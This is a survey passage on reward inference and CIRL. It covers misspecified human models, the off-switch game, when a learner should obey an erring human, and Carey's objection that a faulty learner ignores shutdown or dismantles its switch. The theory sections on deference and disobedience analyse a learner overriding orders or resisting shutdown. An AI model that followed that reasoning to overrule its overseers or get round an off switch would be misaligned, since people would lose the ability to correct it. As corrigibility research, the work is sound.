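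With regret of T^(3/4), halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the √T rate. The bounds also include factors for the number of actions. With four actions each, and taking the unspecified constants to be 1, the bound on the average shortfall drops below 1 only after about 30 billion rounds, or about 25 million with the codebook. Since no round can earn more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing until then. Actual performance could be much better than these worst-case bounds, but the paper is purely theoretical, with no simulations to show by how much.

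### Whether a person could play the steady part

A person couldn't run the human's algorithm in her head. She would have to remember every past goal, solve an optimisation problem over both players' strategies and add carefully controlled randomness. She would also have to ignore the learner's behaviour, since her plan depends only on the goals. If the learner keeps bringing the red object when she presses blue, she has to keep pressing blue until it learns. Most people would probably try the other button, and might run into the corridor problem.

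But people have habits, and a habit can take the place of the plan. If the teacher always signals in the same way, the learner has only one set of responses to find, and its average loss compared with the best response to her habit shrinks roughly as 1/√T. It doesn't need a model of her errors, because it judges each response by the reward that follows. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, the best response to each button is usually still the same, and the learner will find it.

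The remaining loss depends on the cook's habit. If she starts with bread whatever she wants, the learner can't infer her preference from that choice, however many meals they make together. The learner also needs to see the reward, which a real assistant might get from a rating or a complaint that contains errors.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed in advance, independently of what the players do, and people might not meet this condition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent can choose each goal after studying the history of play, no algorithms can match the best fixed pair. In their construction with three goals and two signals, the opponent can always find a goal that the players will get right at most half the time. In hindsight, a fixed convention for the two most common goals would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the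 players lose at least a sixth of a point per round however long they play. Real goals do depend on history, since someone who has had soup three days running may want a sandwich, but they rarely change in the most damaging way possible.

This model doesn't cover ordinary CIRL, where one goal stays fixed through a long interaction, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case to future work. There is a convergence result for a more general form of CIRL, in which the players don't observe each other's actions directly and only the human sees the reward. The learner uses Thompson sampling, which means that it regularly draws a hypothesis at random from its belief and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The players come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, with a probability that approaches 1, if two strong assumptions hold. The first is that the human learns to act optimally in the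 long run. The second is that whenever the learner stays wrong about how good some strategy is, the human can correct it and loses reward if she doesn't, which assumes away much of the difficulty of teaching. Even then, the players may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

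## What happens when the learner misjudges the teacher

The learner's model of the human will always be at least slightly wrong. For example, a pragmatic learner, which treats the human's actions as deliberate hints, may meet a literal human, or a literal learner may meet a pedagogic human. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer when nobody knows which kind of human the learner will meet.

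### A ranking of the four pairs

Write U(human, learner) for the reward that a pair can expect to earn. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic learner is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other learner earns more with her.
2. The pedagogic human adapted her behaviour to the literal learner, so with that learner she does at least as well as the literal human.
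3. The literal learner is a best response to the literal human, so no other learner earns more with her.

The proof assumes that each learner responds perfectly to the kind of human it expects. The human can still make mistakes and have biases, as long as she does no worse with a literal learner when she teaches than when she doesn't. The ranking holds in any common-payoff game, whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the learner's guess.

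Milli and Dragan focus on the two pairs in which the learner is wrong about the human. A literal learner with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal human. The table shows how much the average reward can differ between pairs in the park example, with the same payoffs as before (a gain of 10 for crossing permitted grass and a loss of 3 for crossing forbidden grass). These averages are calculated from the example, not taken from the paper.

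| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pedagogic human | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The pragmatic learner does badly with a literal human because it takes her walk on the pavement as a warning against the grass, and so stays off grass it could have used.

However, a designer can choose the learner but not the human, so the useful comparisons are within each row. Here the pragmatic learner scores 0.25 more than the literal learner if the human is pedagogic and 1 less if she is literal, so it is the better choice only if more than 80% of humans are pedagogic. The theorem doesn't determine how large these differences are, and in other games the gain could exceed the loss. But it guarantees that the literal learner's worst result across these two kinds of human is at least as good as the pragmatic learner's.

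### Sixty people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations by the 60 people in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Both learners started with equal probabilities for all eight possible reward functions, updated them after every step, and finally chose the most probable function. The pragmatic learner used Ho and colleagues' model of teaching, with the settings that had best matched these demonstrations.

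As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the literal learner guessed right slightly more often than the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. These data therefore provide no reason to prefer the pragmatic learner for either group.

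This result is consistent with the proof, because the first inequality holds only if the pragmatic learner has the right model of the pedagogic human. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with programs that followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better, as expected. The difference must therefore come from how real teachers depart from the model.

Their explanation was that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When they simulated a group in which 70% of people taught and the rest only did the task, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still more accurate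 than the literal learner in the simulation, so the people who weren't teaching explain only part of the gap.

Another model represents people who switch between teaching and doing, following the pedagogic model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. The single value that best fitted the teaching group was α = 0.5, and the pragmatic learner was right 97% of the time with humans simulated at that value. When each simulated human instead had the α that best fitted one real person, accuracy fell to 90% again.

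Even mixtures with α = 0.01 and α = 0.99 fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure model. This is probably because each pure model gave almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and mixing in a little of the other model corrected this. Such steps could also explain the pragmatic learner's poor results, since one step with almost no probability under the true goal can ruin a good inference. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest of the gap to unknown differences between people and the model.

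### When a better predictor infers worse

Giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily help it infer the reward function. Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which predicted the demonstrations much better, but the learner's guesses about the reward function didn't improve. They then constructed an example in which better prediction makes inference worse.

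The example has two goals, three actions and nine observations. In kitchen terms, the learner has seen a human's first move nine times and each time later found out which dish she wanted.

| | Tomatoes | Bread | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted soup | 2 times | 1 time | never |
| She wanted a sandwich | never | 2 times | 4 times |
| Model A, for soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, for a sandwich | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
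| Model B, for soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, for a sandwich | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine moves a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times Model B's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

Now suppose the learner has to infer the dish from each move, starting from even odds. Tomatoes always mean soup and meat always means a sandwich, so only the three bread moves are in doubt. With Model A, bread says nothing about the dish, so the learner gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 each time, or 0.125 for all three together. With Model B, bread suggests a sandwich with probability 2/3. That is right twice and wrong once, so the combined probability is (2/3)²(1/3), or 0.148. Model B is the worse predictor but infers the dishes better. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in this last figure, which would reverse the comparison.)

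This example is less worrying than it looks, because Model B's mistake about bread happens to offset a mistake in the learner's prior. The human wanted a sandwich six times out of nine, but the learner started from even odds. If it had started with a probability of 2/3 for the sandwich, Model A would have scored 0.148 and Model B only 0.128.

More generally, a model can also get better at predicting the teacher's actions without getting better at inferring her goal, because inference depends only on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. Suppose she pauses at the same rate whatever she is cooking. A learner that badly misjudges that rate will predict her behaviour poorly, but its conclusions about the dish won't suffer.

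Designers could instead fit the model directly to the task of inferring goals. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute because it involves summing over all possible goals. They suggest it might be better to build simple learners that people find easy to teach.

### The reply from Lazarski and Fisac

Lazarski and Fisac defend the pragmatic learner, arguing that it responds more to what the human does, even when its model of her is inaccurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. In their view, a literal learner tends to be overconfident.

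In the block game, a literal learner whose initial belief in the wide shape is below 1/3 always builds the tall one, while a pragmatic learner chooses the shape based on the human's placement. The next table shows the rewards for an initial belief of 0.2 in the wide shape, again calculated from the game's payoffs and assuming that nobody makes errors.

| Human | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
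|---|---|---|
| Literal, wants the wide shape | 0 | 2 |
| Literal, wants the tall shape | 2 | 1 |
| Literal, on average | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic, wants the wide shape | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic, wants the tall shape | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic, on average | 1.6 | 2 |

The reply identifies a real advantage that the averages don't show. The pragmatic learner always makes the less likely shape for a human who wants it, even if she doesn't know that it is interpreting her actions as hints. The literal learner never does, and all its failures affect people who want that shape and can do nothing to prevent them.

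But Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds in this game, with averages of 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. A literal human who wants the tall shape places her block at the side half the time. The pragmatic learner takes this as a request for the wide shape, so with literal humans it builds the wrong shape in 40% of games, compared with 20% for the literal learner. The human could have prevented this by placing her block on top, but only if she had known how the learner would interpret her move. This control is worth more in a long collaboration, where she can notice the pattern and adjust, than in a single game.

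The better choice of learner in this game depends on the learner's initial belief b in the wide shape. When b is below 1/3, the pragmatic learner earns more on average if the share of pedagogic humans is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). That threshold is 14% for b = 0.3, 50% for b = 0.2 and 78% for b = 0.1. So neither assumption is always safer, if safety means a higher average reward.

Lazarski and Fisac's guarantees cover only humans who make almost no errors, so the reply also doesn't address the result with real teachers. The 2019 data suggest that real teachers depart from the standard model of teaching in ways that hurt a pragmatic learner more than a literal one.

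*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) provides some newer evidence from language models given incomplete instructions by two speakers. "Pragmatic Pia" left out details that a listener could fill in from the context. Without any examples, GPT filled in these details in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. With "Literal Lisa", the interpretation that fitted the context was often wrong. Even when feedback suggested it was likely to be wrong, Claude chose it 92.4% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%.

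People in a related experiment also varied. Some kept the contextual interpretation but with less confidence, while others began to choose more randomly. Keeping it can be reasonable, because the context may still provide the best guess if Lisa's omissions follow no pattern. The study used verbal instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, but it suggests that a listener who starts with a pragmatic interpretation may be slow to abandon it.

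### Choices the human never had

The learner can also be wrong about which options the human was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

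Suppose, for example, that the robot initially gives equal probability to two kinds of shopper, one who prefers the flashy pack by 1 and one who prefers the plain pack by 1. With β = 3, seeing her buy the flashy pack raises its belief that she prefers it to 95%, and a second purchase raises it to 99.8%. If the robot knew that she had seen only one pack, its belief would stay at 50%, because both kinds of shopper would have bought that pack.

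Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the human has access to the best option among all those either she or the learner considers, and by how the learner's list of her options differs from the real list. They leave out cases in which she does something the learner thought impossible, since the learner would then know that its model was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

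Each type of error was simulated 24 times on grids where a robot had to reach a goal with lava on the way. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that knows the human's real options, so it can be negative if the mistaken learner earns more.

| Is the best option open to her? | The learner's list of her options | Learner's typical confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | leaves some out | too high | 0.04 |
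| Yes | includes extra ones | too low | −0.04 |
| Yes | leaves some out and includes extra ones | too high | −0.001 |
| No | includes extra ones | too low | 0.23 |
| No | leaves some out and includes extra ones | no clear pattern | 2.06 |

The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Its two main conditions are that the human makes the same choice from either list, and that swapping the real list with the learner's list gives an equally likely situation. The learner must also use the Boltzmann formula and maximise expected reward under its belief. If these conditions hold, the average regret is zero.

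The proof swaps the human's real options with the ones the learner believes she has. Suppose the learner scores 3 points less than a correct learner because it believes the human's options are list Y when they are really list X. In the swapped situation, the options are really Y and the learner believes they are X. The human makes the same choice, so the learner now scores 3 points more than a correct learner. The two situations are equally likely, so the gains and losses cancel. The supermarket example fails the first condition because the shopper would have bought the cheaper pack if she had noticed it.

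The error in the last row of the table is the most dangerous because the human's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose she can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the learner leaves out the other route and wrongly assumes she could have taken several short, safe ones, it will conclude that she prefers long routes through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Such failures were rare, and the median regret was zero for every type of error. The average regret of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases, including one with a regret of nearly 25, so 24 simulations don't estimate it precisely.

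Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of options when in doubt, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. But a longer list can also mislead the learner, as in the peanuts example, where it wrongly included a pack that the shopper hadn't seen. Freedman and colleagues drew the lists in their simulations at random, but they also tested one realistic bias, in which a human considers only routes that end at the goal because she takes "goal" to mean "end". The best route in that grid avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so her demonstration was poor and the learner's regret was 0.67.

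### Wrong models that still find the right reward

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look beyond the particular errors described so far and ask more generally how a human's behaviour can differ from the learner's model without leading the learner to the wrong goal.

The analysis assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows exactly how often the human takes each action. The learner then picks a reward function that would produce that behaviour if its model of the human were right. The analysis uses two standards for success. The lenient one requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the strict one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

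| Learner's model of the human | Meets the lenient standard if | Meets the strict standard if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | she sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | she follows the Boltzmann formula with any β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (causal entropy) | there is no simple condition | she fits the model with any size of bonus |
| Perfectly rational | she takes all the best actions and no others | never |

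The first condition for the Boltzmann model is quite weak. Suppose tomatoes are best for the human's goal, bread is second best and meat is worst, but she picks tomatoes 60% of the time, bread 10% and meat 30%. A Boltzmann learner will wrongly infer that meat is better than bread, but it will still rank tomatoes first, so it will choose the wrong food only if the tomatoes run out. The condition fails for the smoker who wants to quit, because the action she takes most often is not the best one for her goal.

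The result for β assumes unlimited data, in which case a wrong β only multiplies all the inferred values by the same number and doesn't change their order. The learner in the earlier kitchen example had much less data. It assumed β = 3 when β was really 1, so it was overconfident and stopped watching after one day, and it chose the wrong dish 27% of the time.

The results in the table are for a learner that knows the human's discount factor and what each action leads to. If the learner is wrong about either, nearly every model can fail even the lenient standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a learner that was only slightly wrong would presumably end up with roughly the right policies, but they left the question open.

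### How small errors become large ones

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very far.

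The theorem has three conditions. Actions must have some effect on what happens next, and the learner must consider every possible reward function. The learner's model must also predict the same behaviour when someone adds rewards that cancel out over time, such as a bonus now and a later penalty that is equal after discounting. All three standard models meet this last condition.

A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose a human can follow a plan or do nothing, which is worth 0. From her choices, the learner correctly works out that the plan is worth 1 to her, but it doesn't know when she receives the benefit. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the learner thinks it is 0.88. If the plan pays x now and y one step later, the learner looks for values that satisfy

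x + 0.88y = 1.

One solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Another is a gain of 89 now and a loss of 100 later, since 89 − 88 = 1. But with the human's real discount factor of 0.90, the second solution is worth 89 − 90 = −1. A learner that adopted that solution and later corrected the discount factor would steer her away from a plan she likes. If it had used 0.90 from the start, the ambiguity would have been harmless, because every solution would have been worth 1 to her.

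The problem remains even when the learner's error is smaller. With a discount factor of 0.899, a gain of 1,799 and a loss of 2,000 have the same effect. Slightly wrong probabilities cause similar trouble. A learner that thinks a coin is fair values a bet that wins 100 on heads and loses 100 on tails at 0, but if heads comes up 51% of the time, the bet is worth 2. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any policy that can be calculated from the optimal values of the actions is sensitive to wrong probabilities in this way.

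These examples need large rewards that almost cancel, so a learner that can rule out such reward functions is safer. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may be harmless if the learner knows that only one particular step earns reward. But the restriction must hold for the human's real goal, which designers may not know.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the learner's picture of the human's behaviour, for example because it has seen too few choices. They prove that if a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward function, and the learner considers all reward functions of some fixed size, then an arbitrarily small error of this kind can lead to an almost completely wrong ranking of policies. The Boltzmann formula is such a model. With β = 1, the human picks tomatoes 50.25% of the time if they are better than bread by 0.01 and 49.75%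 of the time if they are worse by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two cases.

This may be less serious in practice than it sounds. A nearly indifferent person loses only 0.01 if the learner gets her preference backwards, but the distance measure ignores the size of the stakes and counts the mistake as total failure. The mistake becomes serious only if the learner uses the inferred reward function where the same preference matters more. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible.

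Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a pessimistic result and an optimistic one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a dial. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom those actions are the most likely, but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong.

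In an example from Hong and colleagues, a human sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a larger θ makes high settings more valuable. She follows the Boltzmann formula, except that when θ is almost 0 she greatly overvalues a range of settings around 1. The range is so narrow that she hardly ever chooses from it. But if the learner sees her choose 1, it infers that θ is close to 1 when θ is actually close to 0. They admit that this human is contrived, since her bias has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data.

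Their optimistic theorem puts a limit on the error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ* is the true goal parameter, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and D is the KL divergence between the human's behaviour and the learner's model, averaged over the states she visits. If c = 2 and D = 0.04, the typical error is at most about 0.2. Reducing D to 0.01 halves this limit.

The theorem requires that a single value of θ fit the data best and that both the human's behaviour and the model be strongly log-concave in θ, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, log-concavity means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. This often seems natural, because raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make anyone switch from chocolate to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple three-by-three grid that violates the condition. In that grid, going up is the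 best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing the human go up is evidence for both high and low values of θ.

Hong and colleagues also show that D shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, so under their conditions a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct goal. This result is compatible with the later theorem by Skalse and Abate, which seems to contradict it, because the two rest on different assumptions. In the example with the plan, the learner had two unknowns, x and y, and many pairs fitted equally well, so there was no single best value. If it had known that y was 0, it would have found x = 1 despite the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a single best-fitting reward function, and that nobody knows how often the log-concavity condition holds. They also object to measuring error by the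 distance between parameters, because two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but reward opposite behaviour.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues support the optimistic view for simple goals. In one test, the learner had to infer the location of a spacecraft's landing pad from how people flew in the video game Lunar Lander. The ten people who provided flights tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human, then gradually moved the learner's model of the human from near-perfect play towards the program. The error in the inferred location fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small remaining mismatch caused a large error.

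The test was fairly easy because the learner had to infer only one number, and its model moved directly towards the truth. Actual research on human behaviour might correct one bias and leave another in place. Chan and colleagues found that mistaking a strong bias for noise can do great harm. The results here are compatible with that finding, because the theorem allows a large error when the model is far from the truth.

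*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a different way to limit the damage when the learner observes the human in several environments. The human can be slightly mistaken about her goal, or more or less random than the learner assumes, as long as some nearby reward function explains her behaviour. With enough data, the reward function the learner infers then works about as well in new environments as her own behaviour does. The guarantee doesn't cover a human who always takes the best action, because the learner needs some randomness in her choices to tell how much better one option is than another.

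## Whether the learner should obey a human who may be wrong

A human can act while the learner watches, give it an order, or switch it off. In the theory, an order, like any other action, gives evidence about the goal but can be mistaken, so the learner has to decide how much weight to give the order.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a small CIRL game with a single decision for the learner. The learner is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the learner has only a belief about it. It can act at once and bypass her off switch, which earns U, switch itself off, which earns 0, or defer by telling her its plan and waiting. If it defers, she either lets it act, which earns U, or switches it off, which earns 0.

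A machine that is certain of its objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off. The off-switch game shows when uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

Suppose that the human never errs. She lets the learner act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so deferring earns the larger of U and 0. On average,

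E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the most the learner can achieve without her, by acting if the average of U is positive and switching itself off otherwise. The left-hand side is at least as large, because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the learner gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

For example, a learner is about to add tomatoes and is 90% sure that the human wants soup. The tomatoes are worth 1 if she wants soup and −1 if she wants a sandwich. Adding them without deferring to her earns 0.8 on average. Deferring earns 0.9, because she stops the learner the 10% of the time it is wrong.

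The argument works only because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch instead worked at random and let the action go ahead with probability q, deferring would earn q × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U], the expected payoff from acting, and 0, the payoff from switching off. A learner that treats being switched off as a random breakdown therefore gains nothing from leaving the switch in place.

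### How often she can be wrong

Now suppose the action yields a gain g with probability p and a loss l otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case.

| The learner's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Act | pg − (1 − p)l |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer | p(1 − ε)g − (1 − p)εl |

Comparing the first and last rows shows that deferring beats acting when

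ε < (1 − p)l / (pg + (1 − p)l).

Deferring beats switching off when ε is below pg / (pg + (1 − p)l). If the gain and the loss are equal, deferring beats acting on the learner's own judgment when ε is below 1 − p. A learner that is 90% sure about the tomatoes should then defer to a human who errs less than 10% of the time and overrule one who errs more often.

A larger penalty for unwanted tomatoes favours deferring. If the penalty is 5 instead of 1, the human error rate above which the learner should act alone rises from 10% to 36%. If the penalty is 10, acting alone has a negative expected reward, so the learner should defer unless the human errs more than 47% of the time, in which case it should switch itself off.

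Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 3, a human facing a gain or loss of 1 errs 4.7% of the time, so the learner should defer until it is 95.3% sure. With β = 1, it should defer only until it is 73% sure. A learner that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler turn it off.

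*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human errors, and finds that the learner's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers several kinds of imperfect human and again finds that the learner will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

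Making the learner very uncertain so that it always defers can make it less useful. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a simulated learner a noisy reading of the human's preference, it earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched the actual noise. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but lowered its reward, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also needs the human's attention to be free. In the tomato example, even a flawless human adds only 0.1 to the expected reward, so the learner should act alone if interrupting her costs more than that. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free feedback among three assumptions that the result can't do without, along with a rational human and a game played only once. ("Corrigible" describes a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

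Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a further limit that the human's decision is the learner's only source of information about U. If the learner had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other sources the learner has and whether its confidence is justified.

### Learning from imperfect orders

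In the off-switch game, the human can only veto one proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order in every round. The learner can follow the order or do something else, and it learns about her goal only from her orders.

Disobedience can help when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human wants soup every day but, with β = 1, orders it only 73% of the time. An obedient learner always has a 73% chance of serving soup. A learner that follows the majority of her orders so far does no better on the first day, but by the ninth day it has a 93% chance.

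The best learner picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the human's orders so far. Following the latest order is one of its options, so it can't do worse on average than a learner that always obeys. If the human never errs, her order is always the best action, so the best learner always obeys. The learner can do better than the orders of a human who does err, but only by sometimes disobeying them.

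Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten options per round, each described by ten random features. As in the grid experiment, the human's goal was a list of weights on the features. She chose her orders by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5 (β = 2 in the paper, whose formula divides by β instead of multiplying). The learner used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make her past orders most probable.

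This learner earned more reward than an obedient one, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible. As it did, the learner obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When the human made more mistakes, the eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to appear because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

Maximum likelihood has two safety advantages, although it isn't the optimal method here. The learner follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, whereas a learner with a strong prior might overrule it. A wrong value of β also doesn't change what the learner does, because it only rescales the estimated weights.

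### When obedience is safer

The learner's advantage over an obedient one can reverse if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose she wants a sandwich on the 40% of days when she has guests and soup on the other days, but the learner's model doesn't include guests. It treats her orders for sandwiches as slips and always serves soup, which is right 60% of the time. An obedient learner is still right 73% of the time.

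Simulations by Milli and colleagues showed the same pattern. A learner with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than one that always obeyed. A learner with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but it still earned more than the one that always obeyed and eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

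One proposed check for missing features has the learner obey for the first ten rounds. For each order, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would have refused too many of them, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on.

With the right features, refusals should be rare. When ten random features describe ten options, each option is the best for some set of weights. If the learner's model contains only price, however, the best option must be the cheapest or the most expensive, so the model can't explain an order for anything in between. In the simulations, the check helped learners with missing features and didn't hurt those with the right ones. But it would not detect the missing guests in the kitchen, because with only two dishes either order makes sense by itself.

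### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these theorems stop applying when something in the machine's design has gone wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the learner's prior includes the true goal and that its reward function is correct for each goal. Carey shows that a single programming error can remove the learner's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

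In his game, the human has one of two equally likely goals. A risky action is worth 2 under one goal and −50 under the other, while a safe action is worth 1 under both. The learner has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it value the risky action at 54 instead of −50. The faulty learner is still uncertain about the human's goal, but it values the risky action above the safe one under either goal, so no order from her can change its choice.

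This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. She can never earn more than 2 in the other games, so she would be better off without the machine. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the learner decides whether to obey it. The faulty learner treats her order to shut down as evidence about which goal she has, and it rates the risky action as good under either goal.

If engineers instead force the learner to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and press the switch if it disobeys. She then earns 1 from a working learner and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But this works only if the learner can't get around the switch. Carey considers two ways to remove its reason to do so:

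- A large reward for shutting down makes even a working learner shut down, so it never does anything useful.
- A payment equal to whatever it expected to earn by continuing makes it almost indifferent. It will then dismantle the switch if the parts have even a trivial use elsewhere.

Carey also found a gap in the check proposed by Milli and colleagues. Suppose the learner's model records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the learner seems to predict her perfectly and passes the check, but once it is free to choose, it takes the bad one repeatedly.

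One reply on the LessWrong page for *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* is that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Carey, because a switch meant as a last resort should depend on as few other parts of the machine as possible. In the off-switch game, it depends on the prior, the reward function and the model of the human. Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, combined with a learner that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could probably still fit within CIRL.

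Later proposals mostly accept that uncertainty about the human's preferences isn't enough. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to maximise the human's reward, which is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine separate reward functions for safety, including one for keeping the switch working, and ranks them above the task reward. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine uses the rewards it receives to learn when to ask for approval, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's preferences. These methods need fewer assumptions about what the machine knows of the human's goal, but engineers still have to implement the new rewards correctly.

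A correct model doesn't guarantee that the human can correct the learner either, as Lazarski and Fisac showed with the literal learner that always built the tall shape. Obeying would also be wrong in some cases, like the toddler's. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may depend on them. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, add that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong too, so their operators should sometimes reject their disobedience.

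### A human who is still learning what she likes

All of this assumes that the human knows her goal. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, she is still discovering it. In each round she asks for one of several options, and the learner, which never sees her payoffs, decides which one she gets.

If she already knew what she liked and made only random mistakes, the learner could give her whatever she had requested most often, and it would make a limited number of mistakes in total, however many meals it served. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows how good the sandwich is but has had soup only once, and that bowl happened to be bad. She keeps asking for the sandwich, and the learner keeps serving it, so neither discovers that the soup is usually better.

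Chan and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid this trap if the human requests the option with the best average to date more often than any other. The learner serves every option from time to time, even when she hasn't asked for it, but does so less and less often. Otherwise it serves her most frequent request. Trying every option helps her eventually learn what each is worth, so her requests settle on the best one and the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

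A human with an even simpler strategy can be easier to help. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", she requests the same option again if it just paid off, and otherwise switches to another at random. On her own she never settles on one option, because even the best one sometimes fails to pay off. But if each payoff is either 0 or 1, a learner helping her can infer the last payoff exactly from her next request, so it can choose as well as if it had seen all the payoffs itself.

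Chan and colleagues tested trained learners with simulated humans who had four options and 50 rounds. With help, humans who used win-stay, lose-shift scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always choosing the best option. This was close to the best unassisted strategy, which fell short by 3.2 points. The table shows how much help changed the total reward, first with the correct model of the human and then with a model that assumed she already knew what she liked.

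| How she chooses | Correct model | Assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
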